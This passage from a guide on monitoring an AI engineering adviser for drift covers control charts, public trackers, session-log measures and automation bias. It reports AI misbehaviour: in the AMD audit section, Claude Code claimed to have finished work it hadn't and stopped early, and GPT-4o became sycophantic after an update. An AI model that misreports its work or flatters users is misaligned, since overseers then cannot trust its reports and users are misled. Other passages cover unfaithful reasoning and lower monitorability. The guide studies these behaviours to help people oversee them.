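so she raises an alarm at 12 or more. If the failure rate rises to 16%, the chance of an alarm is 9.3% each week, and she waits 10.8 weeks on average. One time in ten, she would wait more than 23 weeks.

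If the adviser hasn't changed, she can expect a false alarm about once in 310 weeks. That is more often than the once in 741 weeks a bell curve would give, because small counts of failures are skewed towards high values. *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistical software maker SigmaXL, lists one false alarm in 370 readings for a bell curve with limits on both sides.

The control chart is slow because it ignores earlier weeks. Nine failures are unremarkable once, but should worry the supervisor if they happen four weeks in a row. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up the excess:

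new total = old total + this week's failures − 6.5, or 0 if that is negative

The 6.5 is the reference value. It lies halfway between the expected 5 failures and the 8 that she wants to detect, which is the usual choice according to SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL*. In a normal week, the total shrinks towards zero. She raises an alarm when it exceeds four standard deviations, or 4 × √(50 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 8.49. For example:

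| Week | Failures | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 9 | 10.0 (alarm) |

No single week came close to 12 failures, so the control chart would have stayed quiet. For a failure rate that rises from 10% to 16%, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Average wait for a real alarm | Average time between false alarms |
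|---|---|---|
| Control chart, three standard deviations | 10.8 weeks | 310 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold of four standard deviations | 6.2 weeks | about 600 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold of three standard deviations | about 5 weeks | about 190 weeks |

With the four-deviation threshold, the CUSUM detects drift sooner and raises fewer false alarms than the control chart. The three-deviation threshold is also reasonable, since most laboratories could tolerate one false alarm in three and a half years. These figures are calculated as if each week's problems were a random draw from the laboratory's work, so the supervising researcher should compare them with her own baseline weeks.

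The control chart is still better at catching a sudden, large rise in failures. If the failure rate jumped to 30%, the control chart would have an 86% chance of raising an alarm in the first week, compared with 55% for a CUSUM that started from zero. She can run both on the same data. But she should be wary of adding further rules, such as an alarm for a long run of weeks above the average. In an example from SigmaXL, three extra rules roughly halved the time taken to detect a small shift, from 31 readings to 15, but made false alarms 3.9 times as frequent.

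Neither chart as described will detect an improvement. Three standard deviations below 5 failures is less than zero, so the control chart has no lower limit. A second CUSUM that adds up unusually low counts would detect improvements, which is useful because a sudden one may mean that the problems have leaked. As with probes, she should keep the baseline fixed, here at 10%, so that a slow decline still shows.

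### What public trackers measure

Several independent groups run audits of this kind and publish the results, mostly for coding. MarginLab tests Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of software-repair problems. It runs them directly in Claude Code, without a custom harness, so it tests the product as engineers use it. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the pass rate has to change by about 13.8 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level with 50 tasks, 4.8 points with 350 and 2.3 points with 1,400. A six-point fall would be too small to distinguish from noise in one day's results but would probably show in a week's total.

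The tracker's author made the same point on the forum Hacker News, where he called the daily intervals "quite large and not super useful at the moment". He wanted a bigger sample, but even 50 tasks a day would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, so he ran them on a $200 monthly subscription. A co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended 300 tasks, run five or ten times a day. In the same discussion, a member of the Claude Code team confirmed that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January 2026 and rolled it back two days later. At 50 tasks a day, only a very large effect would have stood out in those two days.

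AI Stupid Level tests more models on fewer tasks. Every four hours, it gives each model seven coding tasks, with seven attempts at each. Once a day, it runs separate tests of reasoning and tool use. On 13 November 2026, it gave Claude Opus 5 a combined score of 94 ± 2.3 out of 100 and reported no sustained decline (AI Stupid Level, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

AI Stupid Level's ±2.3 and MarginLab's ±13.8 measure different things. AI Stupid Level's interval covers how much the score varies when the same tasks are run again. MarginLab treats each task as an independent trial, so its interval also allows for the choice of tasks. The narrower interval is suitable for judging whether a model has changed on those tasks, but not for predicting how well it would do on others.

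The site detects declines with the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM chart, and publishes simulations of how well the test works. When daily scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the test caught every lasting five-point fall within 30 days, after a median of a week, and gave one false alarm in about 4,400 days. With a standard deviation of 5 points, false alarms came about every 180 days. The test misses lasting falls of two points or less. The simulated scores had a steady average apart from the fall, so the test may do worse on a real service whose performance varies over time.

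AI Stupid Level's earlier record shows how badly a tracker can go wrong without such checks. Until 13 September 2026, its hourly test reported an incident whenever a model's 24-hour average fell by 10%, without checking for statistical significance, and it cut off answers at 500 tokens. The site has since retracted all 446 incidents that this produced. It now keeps its tasks private because, it says, providers optimised their models for them when they were public. The site has a commercial interest in drift, as it sells alerts and a service that routes requests away from models with an open alarm, but it publishes its thresholds and mistakes in enough detail for others to check.

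The supervisor can use a public tracker to help date a change she has already found in her own results. A tracker that reports no change is much less useful as evidence that nothing is wrong. On 8 November 2026, AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* reported that none of its 75 detectors (three for each of 25 models) had fired. But the site sends its requests through its own accounts and software, so it would not detect a fault in the laboratory's harness, and it does not test heat-treatment schedules.

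## Reading the adviser's working record

The adviser's working record lists the files it read, the tools it called and any reasoning it displayed while producing each answer. Unlike a metric audit, the record covers the engineers' real requests. It can show that the adviser now works differently, for instance that it quotes a steel's creep strength without opening the data sheet it used to consult, but it can't show that an answer is right.

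### Five measures for engineering advice

If the harness saves every message and tool call, a script can do most of the counting. The supervisor can start with five measures, shown here with figures for an ordinary week at the materials laboratory:

| Measure | Formula | Ordinary week | Innocent reasons for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources opened | Documents opened ÷ recommendations | 600 ÷ 200 = 3.0 | Engineers paste the data into their requests; the document is already open from earlier in the session |
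| Calculations run | Calculated values that came from a tool ÷ all calculated values in the advice | 270 ÷ 360 = 75% | More of the sums are trivial; the laboratory restricted the code tool |
| Unit checks | Recommendations with a recorded conversion or check ÷ recommendations that mix units | 72 ÷ 80 = 90% | A new code library checks units without recording it |
| Abandoned tasks | Tasks that end without the requested result ÷ tasks started | 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8% | An engineer found the answer elsewhere; the service went down; the task was impossible |
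| User corrections | Recommendations an engineer corrected ÷ recommendations an engineer reviewed | 15 ÷ 150 = 10% | A stricter reviewer; vaguer requests; harder work |

The script can separate calculations the adviser ran from those it only asserted by looking for each number from the reply in a tool's output. In the audit's Larson–Miller question, the answer was 48 hours, and the calculation counts as run if a calculator or code returned that figure before it appeared in the reply. An engineer should classify about 30 sessions by hand to see how often the script is wrong.

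All five measures are ratios, so a change in either count can change the result. Suppose the adviser reads six files and then changes a simulation program in two edits, which is three reads per edit. If a new version reads the same six files but makes the change in four smaller edits, the ratio halves. The supervisor should keep both counts. She should also include the work of sub-agents, which are extra model sessions that some advisers start to delegate part of a task. If a sub-agent reads the documents and passes back a summary, a script that covers only the main session will miss that reading.

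### The AMD audit of Claude Code

The best-known attempt to diagnose a decline from session logs concerns Claude Code. In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at AMD, posted an issue on the tool's GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her complaint that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". She wrote that since February it had ignored instructions, suggested incorrect fixes and claimed to have finished work it hadn't. According to TechRadar, she added that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

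The analysis in her issue came from the logs of one engineer, Ben Vanik, who also published it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). It covers 6,852 sessions, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. These are some of the results:

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
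| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Reads as a share of tool calls | 46.5% | 37.7% | 31.0% |
| Edits as a share of tool calls | 7.1% | 13.2% | 15.4% |
| Edits to a file not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The report concluded that Claude had "stopped reading code before modifying it", which overstates what the first row shows. The share of reads fell by a third while the share of edits more than doubled, so most of the fall in the read-to-edit ratio came from extra edits. The fourth row is better evidence because it counts the edits Claude made without looking at the file first.

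According to the report, the cause was shallower reasoning, and the decline in quality "correlates precisely" with the date when Claude Code began to hide the model's reasoning. In Vanik's logs, the share of blocks with hidden reasoning rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 100% on 12 March. It passed half on 8 March, the day users independently reported worse results.

The report estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from the length of a coded signature that Claude Code still stored with each block. Among the 7,146 blocks whose text was visible, signature length and reasoning length had a correlation of 0.971. On this estimate, the median block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March, and was 600 after all the text was hidden.

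Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on GitHub and repeated his answer on Hacker News. He wrote that hiding the reasoning text was "a UI-only change" that affected neither the reasoning nor its budget. The locally stored transcripts lacked the text for the same reason, and he suspected that this had misled the analysis. Claude had written the report and might have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning. He did not dispute that the reasoning had become shorter, and he named two changes that would have affected it: adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason and became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, and the lower default effort in early March.

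The report's own figures support Cherny on the hiding, because the reasoning had shortened before any of it was hidden and hardly changed afterwards. The weekly figures for files read per edit are also hard to square with a cause in March:

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Changes to Claude Code that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
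| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered; hiding begins |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Hiding complete |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug starts to erase earlier reasoning |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

More than four-fifths of the ratio's fall from 6.6 to 2.0 had happened by the week of 16 February. The new model and adaptive thinking are plausible causes, since they arrived a week earlier, but nobody has separated their effects from those of a change in the work. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. By then 26% of his requests came from sub-agents.

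The baseline is also weak. Within the report's "good" period, the ratio fell from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, a larger proportional drop than the one the report was written to explain. Judging by the percentages, the baseline contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 for 8 to 23 March.

Another figure from the report attracted attention but is weak evidence of drift. Vanik wrote a script that blocked Claude from stopping when its message contained phrases such as "good stopping point" or "not caused by my changes". The script fired 173 times in 17 days after 8 March and never before. But Vanik built it in response to the behaviour, adding each phrase after a specific incident, so it may not have existed during the good period. For a fair comparison, he would have had to search the old logs for the same phrases.

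### What Anthropic confirmed

On 23 April, Anthropic published its account, which blamed three changes to the harness:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Faster replies, but users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Older reasoning erased on every turn in some sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
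| Limits on the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | Lower coding quality |

Anthropic had told users about the lower effort in a dialog inside the tool, and a spokesperson told the public that the changelog listed it, according to Fortune (2026). Most users kept the new default. One wrote in the discussion of Cherny's reply that he noticed the change only when quality collapsed, and that he lost perhaps a day of work.

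The bug of 26 March came from a change meant to save money. When somebody resumed a session after more than an hour, its cached copy had expired, so Anthropic decided to delete the older reasoning once and send a shorter prompt. A programming error made the deletion repeat on every later turn. Claude kept working with its most recent block of reasoning but without the earlier reasons for its edits. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the reasoning for the current step was deleted too.

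The length limit was a line in the system prompt that restricted text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 was wordy.

This account confirms that users were right about a decline, but it doesn't confirm the audit's explanation. The logs end on 1 April, so they contain only a week of the bug and none of the length limit. The main claims stand as follows:

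| Claim | Evidence after 23 April |
|---|---|
| Claude Code had become worse for some users | Anthropic confirmed it |
| Claude Code used less reasoning by default from March | Anthropic confirmed it |
| Reasoning had already shortened by two-thirds in late February | An estimate from one user's logs; Cherny named adaptive thinking as a possible cause |
| Hiding the reasoning made the work worse | Cherny denied it, and the audit's estimates count against it |
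| Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy | Anthropic denied that limited computing capacity lay behind the changes; the audit's evidence is weak |

The last claim came from the report's comparison of hours of the day. After the reasoning was hidden, the estimated median was lower off-peak than in working hours, the opposite of what users had suspected. The highest hourly value was based on 13 blocks. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports the denial. In a later account, Anthropic added that the servers running the models were unaffected.

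InfoQ (2026) notes that the account doesn't address users' reports that Claude Code delegated work to Haiku, a cheaper model. A laboratory can investigate this itself if its log records which model handled each sub-task.

### Why Anthropic missed the faults

Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first neither its own use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, and the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Many staff also used a version built for testing new features instead of the public one.

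The bug that erased the reasoning was especially hard to find because it affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An internal experiment with message queues made it harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several layers of tests. Anthropic searched for more than a week before confirming the cause.

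The length limit passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic detected the harm only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means three percentage points, the materials laboratory's audit of 300 problems would probably have missed a drop that size too. If the share of changed answers were the same as in the earlier example, the supervisor would need about 1,200 paired problems for an 80% chance of detecting it.

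All three faults were in the harness, as Simon Willison (2026) also emphasised, where direct probes don't reach. The working record would have given the supervisor a reasonable chance of finding the erased reasoning, provided she separated resumed sessions from the rest. Suppose 30 of the 150 recommendations that engineers review each week come from sessions resumed after an hour, and the bug raises the correction rate in those sessions from 10% to 30%:

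| | Expected corrections | Corrections with the bug | Standard deviations above expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 15 | 21 | 1.6 |
| The 30 from resumed sessions | 3 | 9 | 3.7 |

A chart of all corrections with the usual limit of three standard deviations would raise no alarm, but a chart of corrections in resumed sessions alone would. Splitting the data in every possible way would risk false alarms. The most useful splits match how the harness works, such as fresh, resumed and compacted sessions.

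Each deletion by the bug also caused a cache miss, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The supervisor can watch for these misses by tracking the cached share, the fraction of input tokens that are cached. This share also falls when engineers take longer breaks between messages, so a drop does not necessarily mean there is a bug.

These checks require saved logs. Claude Code deletes old session files automatically, and in the Hacker News discussion the audit's author warned that anyone who had kept the default setting had only their memories to compare against. He recommended keeping the files for a year. The logs should also record more detail than the screen shows. After users complained that Claude Code displayed lines such as "Read 4 files" without naming the files, Cherny directed them to a more detailed mode.

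### Loss of context within a long session

An adviser can also lose information during a long session without any bug, as in the earlier example where it recommended a soak above the furnace's limit. Lin and colleagues included a test for this in GateScope, their tool for auditing gateways. The test is a scripted conversation of 25 turns. The user first gives the model an identity and states a preference, then discusses unrelated topics. At turn 10, the test checks whether the model can still recall the preference. The user then changes the preference and returns to unrelated topics. In the last two turns, the model has to restate its identity and the current preference.

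The researchers ran the conversation five times for each model on each service. These are the numbers of runs that passed, along with the share of input tokens the service reported as cached:

| Model and service | Turn 10 | Turn 24 | Turn 25 | Cached share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, official | 5 | 5 | 5 | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o, `a*yi` | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, `o*ub` | 5 | 5 | 3 | 32.5% |
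| GPT-4o-mini, official | 5 | 1 | 2 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, `o*ey` | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.0% |

GPT-4o-mini failed most of the late checks even on OpenAI's own service, so a gateway's failure on them is not evidence of tampering. The gateway `o*ey` did better than the official service. Lin and colleagues treat that as suspicious too, because the gateway may have been running a different model. They suggest that `a*yi` either substituted a weaker model or silently dropped part of the conversation.

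Five runs are too few to settle most of these comparisons. A fall from five passes to one gives a p-value of about 0.05, and a fall from five to three gives 0.44. With 20 runs, a fall from 20 passes to 14 would give a p-value of about 0.02. The models are also old, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current flagship model would do, but the design is still worth copying.

The supervisor can adapt this test so that the answer shows which earlier information the adviser is still using. At the start of a scripted session, she tells the adviser that the furnace can't exceed 1,100 °C. After some unrelated questions, she says that a worn heating element has reduced the limit to 1,050 °C. Much later, she asks for a schedule for an alloy that would ideally soak at 1,150 °C. An adviser that uses the current limit will stay at or below 1,050 °C and should explain the compromise. A soak at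 1,100 °C suggests that it used the old limit, and a soak at 1,150 °C suggests that it used neither limit.

The script should also make the same request in a fresh session, with the current limit stated beside it. If the adviser fails there too, session length is not the problem. Some runs must continue until the harness compacts the conversation, because 25 short turns may not fill the context window.

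In the engineers' own sessions, she can compare the correction rate in the first ten turns with the rate after the thirtieth. A higher rate late in the session may come from lost context or from harder problems, which are common in long sessions. To find out which, an engineer can take a sample of late requests that went wrong and submit them again in fresh sessions with the relevant facts restated. If most of the new answers are right, lost context is the likely cause. Some answers would have improved on a second attempt anyway, so the engineer should also repeat the requests in a copy of the original session, if the harness can restore one.

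### What visible reasoning adds

Tool calls show what the adviser did. Its visible reasoning can suggest why, which often helps an engineer find the fault. In the discussion of Cherny's reply, one user said he stopped Claude when its reasoning went in the wrong direction, and another said he often realised from the reasoning that he had left something out of his request. For example, an engineer who sees that the adviser has assumed a steel part is annealed may realise that she never specified its condition.

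The amount of reasoning can be informative even when the provider hides the text. Cherny later examined five transcripts from a user who had requested high effort every time. In the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, it had produced no reasoning. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking had allotted too little reasoning to the turns with errors, but the user switched it off and reported similarly poor results. Anthropic's account of 23 April doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes.

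The supervisor should record how many answers used no reasoning tokens. If 10 of 200 answers drop from 1,500 reasoning tokens to none, the average falls by only 5% and the median may not change.

Length is generally a poor measure of quality. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (2026) points out that most studies of reasoning controls compare final accuracy with the length of the completed reasoning. This comparison can't distinguish a setting that improves the answer after a given amount of reasoning from one that only makes the model stop sooner.

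An adviser's written reasoning is incomplete evidence. Providers often hide it or show only a summary, partly to reduce delays and partly, several users suspected, to stop competitors from training their own models on it. The visible part may also omit what influenced the answer. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers gave models hints and confirmed that the models had used them, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 only 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, but newer ones are not necessarily easier to read. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which broadly means that its reasoning is less useful for detecting what the model is doing.

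The supervisor should therefore treat the adviser's visible reasoning as a set of claims to check against the tool calls. If the adviser writes that it has compared two data sheets, the log should show that it opened both. She can calculate the share of such claims in a sample of sessions that no tool call supports. The check works even if the reasoning is unfaithful, because it compares a claim with an action. It will miss anything the adviser does not mention, and it can wrongly count documents as unread if an engineer pasted them into the request.

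## How far to trust the supervisor's own impression

The supervisor sees the adviser's answers every week, so she may notice a change before her tests detect it. OpenAI's experience with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a good reason to take such impressions seriously.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who try each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and finished rolling it out on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on Monday. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*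 (2025) describes the launch as "the wrong call".

The testers were right that something was wrong, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that measured sycophancy. The testers' unease was a good reason to delay the launch and look more closely, but the company couldn't tell from it what to fix.

The A/B tests that favoured the new version also recorded human impressions. OpenAI suspects that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Users in the tests may have liked the new version because of its sycophancy, which also made it harmful.

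We also can't learn much from one success about how often such feelings are right. OpenAI published this case because the launch went wrong, and it didn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless.

### A standard that rises

The supervisor may also feel that the advice has got worse because she now expects more. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looked for this effect in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" before the site reveals the models' names.

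The researchers describe a vote with a simple model. Let q_a and q_b be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and r the lowest quality she will accept. She rejects both answers if

max(q_a, q_b) < r

and otherwise prefers the better one. Suppose the answers deserve 6 and 7 out of 10. A voter who accepts anything above 5 chooses the second. If her threshold rises to 8, she rejects both, although neither answer has changed and she would still rank them in the same order.

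To hold the models fixed, Chen and colleagues kept only votes on pairs in which each model was a dated snapshot or had published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They compared each pair only with itself over time, so stronger models joining the site could not directly affect the result.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Between May to October 2023 and February to August 2024, it rose in all fourteen pairs of models that had at least 50 votes in each period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The ranking was much steadier: in 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those that chose one answer) showed no trend, while the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points in seven and a half months.

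People may have started to ask harder questions, or the companies may have served the same models differently. The researchers tested these and other explanations by repeating the analysis on parts of the data:

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair | 1.71 |
| Easy, single-turn requests in English | 1.30 |
| Pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
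| Pairs of open-weight models | 2.12 |
| Votes between one change to the website and the next | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise also occurred among returning voters, so it wasn't due only to a change in who voted. Newcomers were harsher too from their first recorded vote, which suggests they had formed their standards elsewhere, perhaps by using better models.

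The study is a preprint, and its data end in August 2024. The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people in the same office. The log also contains no text, so the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical requests. They could only look at a set of frequently repeated requests, where the rise was 1.61 points a month but too uncertain to rule out zero. They also couldn't tell whether voters had raised their threshold or become better at spotting flaws.

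Nobody has shown that engineers' standards rise as fast as those of Arena's visitors. If the supervisor's standards rose that fast, the share of schedules she found unacceptable would grow by about 10 percentage points in six months, even if the adviser hadn't changed. But rising standards don't explain every complaint, since Anthropic later confirmed that Claude Code had got worse for some of the users who complained.

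### When expert intuition is reliable

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, concludes that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them, which requires good feedback. Kahneman, a psychologist, spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein studied professionals who use it well. They expected to disagree when they wrote the paper, but largely didn't.

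Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked about particular cases, the interviews brought out a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. So the supervisor shouldn't dismiss a colleague's unease just because the colleague can't give a reason for it. A stock trader, unlike the nurses, has little chance of developing such a skill, because public information that reliably predicted a price would already have changed that price.

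The supervisor meets these conditions for some judgements but not for others:

| Judgement | Valid cues? | Prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this schedule give the required hardness? | Yes | Yes, from a hardness test |
| Will the part survive ten years at high temperature? | Some | No |
| Is this answer careful, judging by how it reads? | Weak | Only if somebody checks it |
| Has the provider changed the model? | They differ from one change to the next | Rarely, since many changes go unannounced |

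Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being expert at some of a job's tasks but not others, and they consider it the rule among professionals. An engineer with twenty years' experience in heat treatment may be excellent at judging a schedule but have almost no practice at recognising drift in an AI adviser. Even if she has used one every day for a year, she may have seen only two or three real changes, and learnt about one of them from a changelog.

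How well the adviser writes is a particularly poor guide to its accuracy. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of errors in conversations between people and language models, found that fluent language and the way a model cites sources strongly shape people's evaluations and can mask factual errors. An update that made the adviser's prose smoother could therefore raise the supervisor's opinion of it even as its numbers became less accurate.

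The supervisor could also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them himself. Similarly, if the supervisor suspects that the adviser's code has got worse and therefore checks only code, every mistake she finds will support her suspicion, while she misses the mistakes in the schedules.

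A supervisor's certainty about whether an adviser has drifted is little evidence that the supervisor is right. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill or from a faulty shortcut.

### Errors that reviewers accept

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on security auditing, distinguishes two resulting errors. People commit an error of commission when they follow bad advice, as an engineer would by using a holding time of 12 hours when the right answer is 48. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag, such as a schedule that lacks a tempering step. In both cases, the supervisor may feel that the adviser is fine because nobody has noticed its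 mistakes.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

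The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may exist because participants lost correct advice on three cases, rather than because the wrong advice misled them.

Other experiments compared experts' judgements of similar material with and without bad advice, or before and after seeing it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A laboratory that has had months of good advice is in a similar position to these radiologists after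 the first 10 mammograms.

The effect was much smaller in a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where experts first recorded their own estimate of the proportion of tumour cells in a sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times (about 7%). They also corrected 29 of their own mistakes by following good advice. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

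Some evidence also suggests that professionals resist automation bias when the work is their own. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found the bias with four that didn't, all of which had tested domain experts on tasks from their own field. Several of the others had paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, which gave the workers little reason to check carefully. The supervisor's engineers have more reason to check, because they will have to deal with the consequences if a batch is ruined.

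The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. If an engineer has to fill in a form for every bad answer, the laboratory will probably record fewer bad answers.

Errors were more common in these experiments than in the laboratory's work. Half the recommendations to one group of physicians were wrong, as were 30% of the later suggestions to the radiologists. In an ordinary week at the laboratory, 16 of 200 answers (8%) are wrong. A reviewer who rarely sees an error may look less carefully, so the supervisor should measure her own detection rate instead of using one from a trial.

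### Feeling faster and being faster

People can also misjudge how much an AI tool helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for the research organisation METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%.

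The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In a follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for ten of the original developers and 4% for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and left them out of the study. It thinks developers in early 2026 were probably working faster with AI than in the first trial.

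The gap between believed and measured speed may have outlasted the slowdown, but the evidence is thin. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR warned that the answers might not be accurate. Its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group studied, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

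These studies are only indirectly relevant to drift, because they measured how having AI at all affects speed rather than how the quality of its advice changes from month to month. But if experienced developers can use a tool for months and be wrong about whether it saves them time, the supervisor should not assume that she would notice a six-point fall in the adviser's accuracy.

### Write the impression down first

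The supervisor can make her impressions more useful by recording them every week before she opens the charts. She should write whether the adviser seems better, worse or the same, on which tasks, and how sure she is, with an example. If she looked at a falling chart first, she would probably find faults in answers she would otherwise have accepted.

The note should also propose a test. For example, "it seems too agreeable" could become "it accepts whatever temperature the engineer suggests". An engineer can check that by sending the same question twice, once with a sensible suggestion and once with a bad one. OpenAI's testers felt vaguely uneasy, but nobody turned that unease into a test of this kind.

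After a year, she can compare her notes with the metric audits. Suppose the adviser was worse than usual in 10 of 100 weeks, and she wrote "worse" in 6 of those and in about 13.5 of the other 90. When she writes "worse", the chance that she is right is then

6 / (6 + 13.5) ≈ 31%

That is three times the usual 10%, which justifies an extra audit but not a change of adviser. These rates are invented, and because real declines are rare, she will need a long record to estimate her own. Until then, she can treat a bad impression as a reason to test sooner.

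The same habit helps with single answers. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on an AI system's recommendation if they have to decide for themselves before they see it. An engineer can't do this for 200 answers a week, but he could estimate the soak time for five schedules before reading the adviser's answers.

### Compare the answers blind

Since comparisons were more reliable than absolute verdicts on Chatbot Arena, the supervisor should also judge the adviser against the laboratory's frozen reference model. A colleague takes 20 of the week's requests, sends each to both models in fresh sessions, gives the replies the same plain layout, and shuffles their order. For each pair, the supervisor chooses the better answer, marks whether each answer is acceptable, and guesses which came from the adviser. If her guesses are nearly always right, the comparison isn't blind, and someone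 less familiar with the adviser's style should judge instead.

Suppose she prefers the adviser in 15 of the 20 pairs. If the two were equally good, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the chance of at least 15 preferences for the adviser would be

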